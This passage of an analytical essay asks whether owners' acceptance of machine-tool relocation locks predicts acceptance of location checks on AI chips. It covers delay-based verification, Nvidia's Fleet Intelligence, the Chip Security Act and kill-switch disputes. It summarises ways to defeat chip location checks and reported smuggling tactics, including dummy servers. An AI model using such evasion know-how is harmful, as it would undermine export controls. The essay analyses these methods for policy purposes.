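A vendor could use remote monitoring to spot a machine that had crossed a border without waiting for anyone to request an unlock code, though neither DMG MORI nor Mazak describes doing so. A smuggler could remove the SIM card or block the signal. The vendor would then see only that the machine had stopped reporting, which would also happen if the owner switched it off.

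Telemetry might also help detect an owner who makes weapons parts at the approved address, which no relocation lock does. Running hours and alarms would not expose this, since a missile part and a pump part can take equally long to cut. The vendor would need the part programs, or something close to them. Honest shops want to protect this information more than any other, so they would find a check on what a machine makes much harder to accept than a check on where it is.

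### How willing manufacturers are to share

The best available evidence on whether customers want monitoring comes from contracts, and it is mixed. DMG MORI's EU customers accept monitoring when they buy the machine, but this is weak evidence that they want it, because consent is part of the purchase. A buyer who needs a particular five-axis mill is unlikely to reject it over a data clause, and may not have read the clause. The share of customers who have objected since they gained the right to would be much better evidence, but DMG MORI has not published it.

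A Mazak customer who pays £600 a year for monitoring has decided that the service is worth the disclosure. The manager who spoke to MTD magazine said that about 40 per cent of customers used iCONNECT, a free portal that offers manuals and software updates, but gave no figure for paying subscribers.

Other makers have also treated continuous monitoring as an extra. Under the service terms of TRUMPF (2019), a German maker of sheet-metal cutting and bending machines, each machine stored performance data in its own control unit. TRUMPF collected the data in real time only from machines set up for its Cloud Connect service.

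Some buyers have accepted terms that protect them very little. Under Mazak's *Terms & Conditions* for US sales, which carry a 2016 copyright date, any technical or commercial information a buyer gives Mazak is disclosed "on a non-confidential basis", while the buyer must keep Mazak's information secret. These terms do not mention remote monitoring, which a separate agreement may well cover. They still suggest that buyers either do not notice such clauses or lack the bargaining power to remove them.

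Blues, which sells wireless modules for connecting equipment, describes more resistance. It says machine shops keep their CNC machines on isolated networks and their IT staff are "deeply skeptical" of anyone who wants to plug in a maker's monitoring device. Blues has an interest in saying so, because its product sends data over a mobile network instead of the factory's. But the concern is plausible, and the Mazak manager also advised factories to keep their machines off the open internet and separate from their office computers.

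A built-in mobile connection bypasses this resistance because the factory's IT staff do not have to approve the connection and their firewall cannot block it. The resistance itself may remain.

A vendor that wants to control diversion therefore has a reason to keep the lock separate from the monitoring service. If DMG MORI relied on its mobile connection to check where machines were, an EU customer could end the checks within 14 days by objecting to the data terms. The lock does not depend on that consent, so even a customer who refuses to share any program names needs DMG MORI's approval to restart a machine after moving it.

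## Location checks for AI accelerators

The United States has barred exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware). Most of these chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling them to China, according to *To Track or Not to Track* (The Wire China).

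Huang has since changed position. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Because Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to keep denying it, his testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much.

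The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS. It puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate supports the view that smuggling is substantial, but the range is too wide to support any precise figure.

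Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating. A vendor that relies on inspections learns little when a customer blocks them, which is one reason to want chips that provide evidence of their location.

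### A limit set by the speed of light

GPS positions and internet addresses are as easy to fake for a chip as for a machine tool, and researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends delay-based location verification instead, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

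1. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.

The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip took a time *t* and the signal travelled at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 from the server, because the signal covers the distance twice. In optical fibre, *v* is about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

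The chip may be much closer than this limit, because internet traffic gets held up at busy routers and takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow that travelled 11,050 kilometres to reach New York, about 7,500 kilometres away. Such delays increase the calculated maximum distance, but the chip still can't be farther away than that.

It is therefore easier to rule out a location than to determine exactly where a chip is. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 15 milliseconds of sending a request. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in mainland China, which is further away. It could be in Singapore or Bangkok, but this doesn't matter if the only aim is to keep it out of China.

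The reply has to be faster where a permitted city is close to a forbidden one. The table applies the formula to three pairs of cities, using IAPS's approximate distances. The last column assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which even a radio or satellite link cannot exceed.

| Server's city | City to rule out | Distance | Slowest useful reply, at fibre speed | Slowest useful reply, at light speed |
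|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

Ordinary connections can be far slower than this. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply that slow gives a distance limit of 35,600 kilometres, which doesn't rule out any location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

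The verifier therefore needs servers near the chips, with good connections to them. IAPS thinks North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only a few servers. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia are closer to restricted countries, so they would need about one server for each major city or subregion.

If the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, no one can cheat by sending signals faster than the limit, but many correctly located chips will reply too slowly to pass. After some trials with real servers, IAPS thought this might happen more than half the time. Using the speed of light in fibre lets more of these chips pass, but someone could cheat by sending signals by radio, which is faster than fibre.

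IAPS estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, because the chips would need new software but probably no new hardware. The estimate presumably leaves out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which could easily be the larger expense.

With enough servers, a verifier can also estimate a chip's location by drawing a circle around each server and finding where the circles overlap. The error is typically between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, so even at best a verifier could not distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

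### What a timely reply leaves out

A reply within the time limit does not show who is using the chip or what they are doing with it, so a chip can pass a location check while someone in another country uses it remotely. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

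The US Commerce Department has tried to deal with remote use through licensing. In November 2026 it introduced rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

A missing reply may mean only that the chip is switched off, as with a machine tool that stops reporting. IAPS suggests combining the check with a central registry that lists each chip, its buyer and its declared location. Regulators would then know which chips should be replying, and could investigate a buyer whose chips all stopped replying at once.

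There are also several ways to cheat:

- **Slowing the replies.** This makes the chip's possible area larger, so that it includes a permitted country. In one experiment that IAPS cites, it shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. It fails if the verifier sets a firm time limit and does not clear any chip that misses it.
- **Speeding them up.** A private fibre line avoids the delays of the public internet, which can mislead a system that estimates distance from typical delays. It can't beat the limit for fibre, although a radio link might.
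- **Taking over servers.** Someone who controls a third of the servers could shift the estimated position by about 700 kilometres, by IAPS's account.
- **Stealing the key.** The server really measures the distance to the secret key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, another device can answer from a permitted country while the chip works elsewhere.

IAPS concludes that the check would probably deter companies that fear being caught. A government that did not mind being caught could defeat it, but would have to keep up the deception for every chip and would sometimes make mistakes.

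A chip also keeps running after a failed check. IAPS treats "region locking", which shuts down or slows a chip when nobody can verify its location, as a separate feature that regulators could add later. Region locking would be closer to a machine tool's relocation lock, and it has been much more controversial than the timing of messages.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not released it, according to The Standard's version of the report, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software would use time delays and the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and can prove that a chip is genuine.

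Nvidia then publicly described an opt-in service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it sells for AI). The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence.

The agent collects far more than location. Nvidia (2026) lists the GPUs' usage, power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use and its installed software drivers. The list does not include the customer's data or AI models. These measurements would still show how busy a data centre is, and thousands of chips running near full capacity for weeks would probably suggest that the customer was training a large model.

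According to Nvidia, the agent can only read data, not change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. The software lets customers monitor their whole fleet and warns them of faults and overheating, which gives honest operators a reason to install it even if they have no interest in export controls.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Nvidia's announcement of the general release describes "compute zones", which group servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but does not mention measuring delays. If customers assign servers to zones, the zones only record where customers say the servers are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for export-control audits by BIS, but did not explain how. Fleet Intelligence may use the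 method that Reuters described, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Nvidia is clearer about how it checks a chip's identity. The GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the chip. An Nvidia service then compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. This works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On older Hopper chips, such as the H100, Fleet Intelligence can monitor temperature but does not verify that the chip is genuine.

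By 30 November the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a respectable number for optional software, but it is below the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone, and a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Smugglers are unlikely to enrol their chips, so a voluntary service mostly covers the customers who least need checking.

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. A November report had already described a narrower requirement that cloud providers in Southeast Asia join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

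Missing data is more informative when reporting is required. If a neocloud enrols 5,000 GPUs and 800 of them stop reporting, Nvidia has a reason to ask where they went. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites, where it could check whether the missing chips had failed or been moved. But the requirement does not cover a trader who buys servers second-hand, or a shell company that says it is not in the cloud business.

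### The Chip Security Act

Legislation may soon give Nvidia less choice about location checks. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed computer chips during an earlier career in science, told Reuters of plans for a bill under which regulators would write rules for tracking chips and for preventing those without the right licence from booting up.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster introduced that month with the Republican Bill Huizenga, focused on tracking. It would have required chipmakers to equip their products with "location verification", The Wire China reported.

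Later amendments gave the government and the industry more flexibility. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that were feasible at enactment.

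That mechanism need not involve the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals as options. The Commerce Department would choose among them. A company attestation is much like the promises that buyers of Japanese machine tools make to METI, and would by itself add little to existing paperwork.

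Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two reasonable criticisms of the bill. "Periodic" inspections might be predictable, which would give a dishonest owner time to bring chips back or borrow some for the day. The deadlines are also longer than in the 2025 version, a change Rehman attributes to industry pressure. This is a guess, but the Semiconductor Industry Association did publicly oppose the bill.

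The requirement that Rehman quotes is for a way to find out whether someone has diverted a chip. A timing check or an inspection would meet it without any ability to switch the chip off. But the requirement doesn't prohibit a disabling function, and the bill defines a security mechanism as something enabled by software, firmware or hardware, which could include one. A buyer who wanted assurance that the Commerce Department would never ask for a disabling function would need an explicit ban.

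The Chip Security Act was not law as of early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Negotiators expected to publish the defence bill's final text in December. If they include the Chip Security Act, its practical effect will depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

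### Whether the check is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection matters legally as well as politically, because the committee's version requires only feasible techniques.

Foster has since given a different account of Nvidia's view, telling MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposed measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in the measures being seen as feasible, but the account is consistent with the reports that Nvidia had already demonstrated location software.

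The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The group also says a location check would need little technical change because chips already send out data on temperature and power.

Trade associations replied that the technology needs validation at a global scale before it becomes mandatory. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The Action Fund's objection is fair, but a prototype that locates a few chips correctly does not show how often a worldwide system would wrongly flag a data centre because of a slow connection. A gradual introduction could measure that error rate. Fleet Intelligence already runs on enough chips for such a trial, but Nvidia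 would need to add timing checks and publish the results.

Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar system to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the data centres, so it has far less reason to worry that the operator will falsify replies.

### Kill switches and backdoors

China objected before Nvidia had released any location software. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20, a chip it sold in China. Citing unnamed American AI experts, they said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). They also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said they were acting to protect Chinese users' data security.

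The regulators did not identify the experts, and Nvidia denied the allegation. The regulators may also have had other motives, since suspicion of American chips encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. Still, customers in any country could reasonably worry about a supplier that can locate their computers and turn them off, particularly if a foreign government can give that supplier orders.

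Nvidia gave its fullest reply in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. A kill switch lets someone else disable the chip, and a backdoor gives hidden access to it. His main argument was that hackers and hostile governments could also use a permanent weakness built into hardware. He distinguished such weaknesses from features like a phone's remote wipe, which are optional software under the user's control.

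The argument is strong against a secret or permanent means of disabling chips, because an attacker who learned how to use it might shut down hospitals' or banks' computers as well as smugglers' with a single command. It is much weaker against a timing check, since a thief who stole the verifier's records would learn roughly where some chips were but could not disable them.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia describes its own software as strictly observational, so it could not switch off chips that turned out to be in China. The information might still help investigators work out how the chips got there.

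The distinction between tracking chips and disabling them may not satisfy Beijing, because its regulators complained about both. The distinction may also become harder to maintain if the location check is compulsory. Reber defended phone features partly by saying that users choose them, and a neocloud required to install Fleet Intelligence would not have that choice, even though the software cannot disable anything.

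### What buyers have said

The few customers who have commented publicly have been fairly positive, but mostly about features other than location. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tested Fleet Intelligence before its general release. In Nvidia's announcement, Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised its alerts and fleet health reports but did not mention location. A company's own announcement is unlikely to include complaints.

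Richard Rudometkin is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the Commerce Department's rules added a new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help customers get approval for GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

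Rudometkin sells the chips and is not subject to the monitoring, so this is only indirect evidence of what data-centre operators think. It suggests that some objections would fade if the check made licences easier or quicker to get. Nvidia has not promised that benefit. It announced that neoclouds abroad must use Fleet Intelligence, but the Commerce Department still decides on their licences.

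## How far the machine-tool evidence applies to AI accelerators

Few operators of AI accelerators have said publicly whether they would tolerate location checks. Owners of machine tools have lived with relocation locks since 2001, so their experience is a natural place to look for an answer. The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers of machine tools accepted relocation locks.
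2. They did so because the burden was small and the purpose was legitimate.
3. Location checks on AI accelerators would put a similar burden on similar buyers.
4. Those buyers would therefore accept the checks.

The argument fails if machine-tool buyers accept the locks for a reason that doesn't apply to chips, such as not knowing the locks exist.

### What buyers accepted

Customers kept buying machines with locks, which shows a fairly weak kind of acceptance. DMG MORI probably would not have extended its lock to its German factories if most customers had refused it. Komatsu, another Japanese manufacturer, also issues relocation passwords to owners, according to its *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*. But without sales figures, nobody can tell how many buyers chose other manufacturers because of the locks.

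Some people did accept the lock's purpose. One commenter on Boing Boing defended it by pointing out that such machines can make pump impellers for uranium enrichment plants, adding that "we're not talking about garden gnomes". Another, who planned to buy a CNC mill, called the lock "an interesting feature". These are only two anonymous people, though the second was a likely customer.

### Other reasons for putting up with a lock

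Buyers may have accepted the locks because they had few alternatives. At least five Japanese makers fitted them by 2009. The commenter who planned to buy a mill ranked DMG Mori first in its class for precision and speed, and said the second-tier makers Mazak and Haas had begun to catch up. Mazak already fitted locks, and Haas now fits motion sensors to some machines. Buyers of AI accelerators also have little choice, because Nvidia dominates the market. They might therefore comply with a location check they dislike, but only until another company sells a good enough chip without one.

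Many buyers may not have known about the locks. In 2008 Vernyi named only Citizen and Mazak as fitting them, and wrote that if other makers did so, "they have not publicized the fact". Mori Seiki had been fitting them since 2006. If a trade magazine editor had not heard about that, many machine shops probably hadn't either. Buyers of AI chips are much less likely to be surprised by location checks, because Congress, Nvidia and the Chinese government have all argued about them in public.

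Owners also seldom move large machines, and an owner who never does may never notice the lock. A verifier would check an accelerator repeatedly, even if nobody had moved it. A check that the chip passes takes a fraction of a second and requires nothing of the owner, so the frequency matters mainly because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Owners of machine tools already depend on the vendor. Komatsu issues its passwords through the same registration scheme that offers owners repair advice and quotations for spare parts. An owner who needs a machine recalibrated after a move will call the vendor anyway, so asking for a code adds little work. Data-centre operators rely on Nvidia for software, but they don't need its technicians to recalibrate a server after moving it.

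The available evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct, and several may be true at once. In the 2014 dispute over Mori Seiki's mills, the owner reportedly had not known about the lock, moved the machines early and faced a month's wait. The outcry that followed suggests that buyers will complain about a lock when it places a large burden on them.

### Lost time and false alarms

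Suppose an owner moves a machine once in ten years, or about 3,650 days. The machine loses 0.03 per cent of that time if the vendor takes one day to issue the code, and 0.8 per cent if the vendor takes 30 days. If the machine earns €100 an hour for eight hours every day, the one-day wait costs €800 and the 30-day wait costs €24,000.

| Moves in ten years | Time lost with a one-day wait | Time lost with a 30-day wait |
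|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 8% |

The short wait is realistic, since Haas typically reviews a customer's photographs within one business day. The Mori Seiki owner reported the long wait. The lock's burden on an honest owner therefore depends far more on the vendor's service and the owner's habits than on the device.

Accelerators create a different problem because one operator may have thousands of them, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms. If a data centre has 10,000 chips, all where they should be, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm in any month, the operator will get an average of ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year. A factory with 100 machines, each moved once in ten years, would need only ten unlock codes a year.

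The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, but a simple calculation can produce it. IAPS thought that a correctly located chip might reply too slowly more than half the time under the strictest time limit, but a chip needs only one fast reply to pass. If each attempt has an even chance of failing and the verifier allows ten attempts a month, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent.

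That calculation treats the attempts as independent, and they probably wouldn't be. If a data centre has a slow connection, its chips may all fail together, month after month. The average could still be ten alarms a month across many data centres, but most operators would get none and a few would get thousands.

How much an alarm disrupts work depends on the response to it. If the chip keeps running and an employee spends two hours answering the verifier's questions, ten alarms a month take 20 hours of staff time, which a company with 10,000 accelerators can easily spare. If each alarm instead stops one chip for a day, the data centre loses ten of its roughly 304,000 chip-days a month, or 0.003 per cent. That is about an eighth of the share of time the machine tool loses to a one-day wait.

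But a large training run divides a calculation among thousands of accelerators that must stay synchronised, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If each stoppage delays the whole data centre by an hour while staff bring in a spare, ten stoppages in a month waste ten of its 730 hours, or 1.4 per cent. This loss is worse than the machine tool's 30-day wait.

False alarms cause more delay in larger clusters. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 chips. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce 100 alarms a month. If each alarm caused an hour's delay, the developer would lose 14 per cent of its time. A developer could therefore easily tolerate this rate in a check that only reports a chip's location, but not in one that shuts chips down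 automatically.

### Moving, counting and inspecting chips

Location checks could also require inspections. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate delay-based location verification as "not invasive" and on-site inspection as "invasive". They suggest running location verification continuously and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. Inspectors could not visit a data centre for each of ten isolated alarms a month, so the verifier would have to handle most of them remotely and reserve visits for larger groups of missing chips.

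Chips are harder to inspect than machine tools because they are easier to move. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Doing the same with a five-axis mill would mean installing and then removing a machine that weighs several tonnes.

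Servers are also easier to fake than machine tools. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced the servers they had shipped with dummies bearing copied serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. When people are willing to do this, photographs of a serial-number plate, like Haas's, would be poor evidence of where a server is. A reply signed with a key inside the chip is much better evidence, because a dummy server cannot produce one.

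The large number of chips also makes paper records less reliable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched over a production run and accounted for every sealed crate in transit. This is expensive and difficult to do for millions of chips. A maker of five-axis machines, by contrast, could follow each sale, as DMG MORI does when it sends an employee to the site.

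The machine-tool lock protects a machine before its first use, when a location check would do little to protect a chip. A new Mazak does not run until someone enters a code, so a machine stolen from a warehouse won't start. Delay-based verification offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in storage, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, and stolen chips would work normally.

### Secrecy and the power to disable

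Experience with relocation locks is relevant to delay-based location checks because neither reveals to the vendor what the owner is working on.

The machine-tool evidence is much less relevant to software that also reports how hard the chips are working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work, but an honest company would not disguise its work. An AI developer might be happy for Nvidia to know which country its chips are in, but not to know when it has started a major training run.

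The lock is more severe than a location check because it stops the machine from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a chip with the kind of location check it supports would keep working after someone moved it. In this respect, machine-tool buyers accepted a stricter control than supporters of location checks now ask chip buyers to accept.

A motion sensor locks a machine only when the machine moves or shakes. In the designs that makers have described, the vendor cannot remotely stop a machine that is standing still, so an owner who does not move it has little to fear from a dispute with the vendor or the Japanese government. A vendor that could disable chips remotely might stop every chip in a country at once, and the owners could do nothing to avoid it. Buyers' tolerance of relocation locks is therefore poor evidence that they would accept remote disabling.

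Some proposals fall between a check and a remote switch. CNAS describes "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a licence to operate and slows down or turns off once it has used the licence up. This resembles Haas's payment lock, but Haas's customers eventually get a permanent code, while a chip's owner would have to keep renewing the licence. CNAS does not advocate giving anyone the power to shut down chips at will.

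### ASML's machines

Chipmaking equipment is a useful intermediate case between machine tools and AI accelerators. It is large and needs regular servicing, like a machine tool, but is also central to American efforts to limit China's AI industry. The leading supplier is ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML makes all of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It also ships 90 per cent of the next most advanced kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

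In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, an EUV machine is about the size of a city bus, sells for more than €200 million and needs regular servicing and updates, through which ASML could force it to shut down. The report is plausible because the machines depend heavily on ASML's software, but ASML has not confirmed it and declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked.

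If the report is right, the world's most important chip factories run on machines that a foreign supplier can turn off. Their owner, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, has its own reasons to keep the factories out of an invader's hands, and it cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades* reports that TSMC also had its own ways of disabling the machines. TSMC's acceptance of this arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a cloud company in Malaysia that worries about being cut off by Washington would accept similar controls on its AI chips.

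ASML has less power over its DUV machines, and Nikon and Canon of Japan also make DUV machines. In November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued against Western limits on servicing machines in China, saying ASML would lose control of them and other companies' technicians would take over immediately (凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026)). He also suggested that export controls lead the people they cut off to develop their own supply sooner.

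Fouquet had a commercial reason to say this, because China has accounted for as much as 41 per cent of ASML's revenue. He gave the warning while American lawmakers were considering the MATCH Act, which would ban servicing critical tools in advanced Chinese chip factories (CNAS, 2026). Still, his reasoning fits the idea that buyers tolerate a vendor's control when they cannot do without the vendor. AI accelerators can run for years without a visit from Nvidia, so Nvidia has less of this leverage over its buyers than ASML has over buyers of EUV machines.

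Even ASML has had trouble convincing Washington that it knows where its machines are. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). If ASML has a continuous record of each machine's location, that record has not settled the dispute in public.

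Other makers know less about where their machines are. Chris Miller, who studies the semiconductor industry at Tufts University, found cases in which the original makers "had no idea" where their chipmaking machines were after several resales (Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*). Miller expected governments to require tracking and thought the companies that sell the machines would be open to it, because they already want to know who their customers sell to. An owner who hopes to resell a machine without telling the maker would be less open to it.

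### The precedents that AI governance authors use

Proposals for governance features on AI chips seldom seem to use machine tools as a precedent. CNAS's 2024 paper instead cites Apple's iPhone, which blocks unauthorized software, and Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres. It also mentions video games that use a security chip to prevent cheating. Its cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that gave officials access to private data.

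Ansari compares the hardware with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nuclear inspections and argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, takes its precedent from American law, which lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to export licences.

None of these examples shows whether customers will accept a feature that enforces export rules against them. Apple's security chip protects the phone's owner, partly by deterring theft, and Google is checking its own property. IAEA inspectors deal with governments, and the Commerce Department's legal power to impose a condition does not make buyers like it. Machine tools are a closer match, because the lock mainly serves the vendor and the licensing authority while inconveniencing the owner.

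The Japanese experience is particularly relevant to CNAS's recommendation that the Commerce Department normally approve exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips have secure location verification, and normally refuse them if they don't. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that reliable location reports could allow companies to keep selling to countries that might otherwise face new controls.

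METI's 2014 rule on stock sales was similar, and exporters accepted it only where it opened a new market. CNAS's proposal could divide opinion in the same way. When CNAS wrote, the Commerce Department already tended to approve licences for Vietnam and the Emirates, so buyers there might see the condition as a new restriction. They would be more likely to welcome it if the alternative were a ban.

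### The case for and against the precedent

The best argument for the precedent is that machine-tool owners accepted a heavier burden than a simple location check would impose. A moved machine stays off until the vendor agrees to unlock it, whereas an accelerator that passes a delay-based check keeps working without any action by its owner. Mazak accepted that it might lose customers over its locks, and it is still in business. Anyone who predicts that a location check would drive buyers away from Nvidia has to explain why locks did not drive them away from Mazak or DMG MORI.

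The best argument against applying the machine-tool evidence to AI chips is that opposition to location checks on chips has little to do with inconvenience. Machine shops complained about lost production and about needing permission to move their own property, whereas China's cyber regulator complained about "serious security issues" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* warns that American tracking of AI chips would expose Europe to a new level of risk, including real kill switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A quick and accurate check would do little to reassure people who distrust the government behind it.

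Nvidia's assurance that its chips have no kill switches may not reassure them either, because a later law or software update could change that. The worry has some basis in research, since O'Gara and colleagues discuss using location reports to deactivate chips in countries under export controls.

The objection about trust is strongest for governments and for companies that run essential services. Many smaller cloud companies are more like machine shops. They want the equipment, have little bargaining power and may care more about getting a licence quickly than about who can see which country their chips are in. The machine-tool record is reasonable evidence that these companies would tolerate a check that only reports location, if false alarms are rare and quickly resolved. Nvidia's new requirement that neoclouds outside the United States install Fleet Intelligence should soon provide more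 direct evidence, if Nvidia publishes how many comply and how many buy other chips instead.
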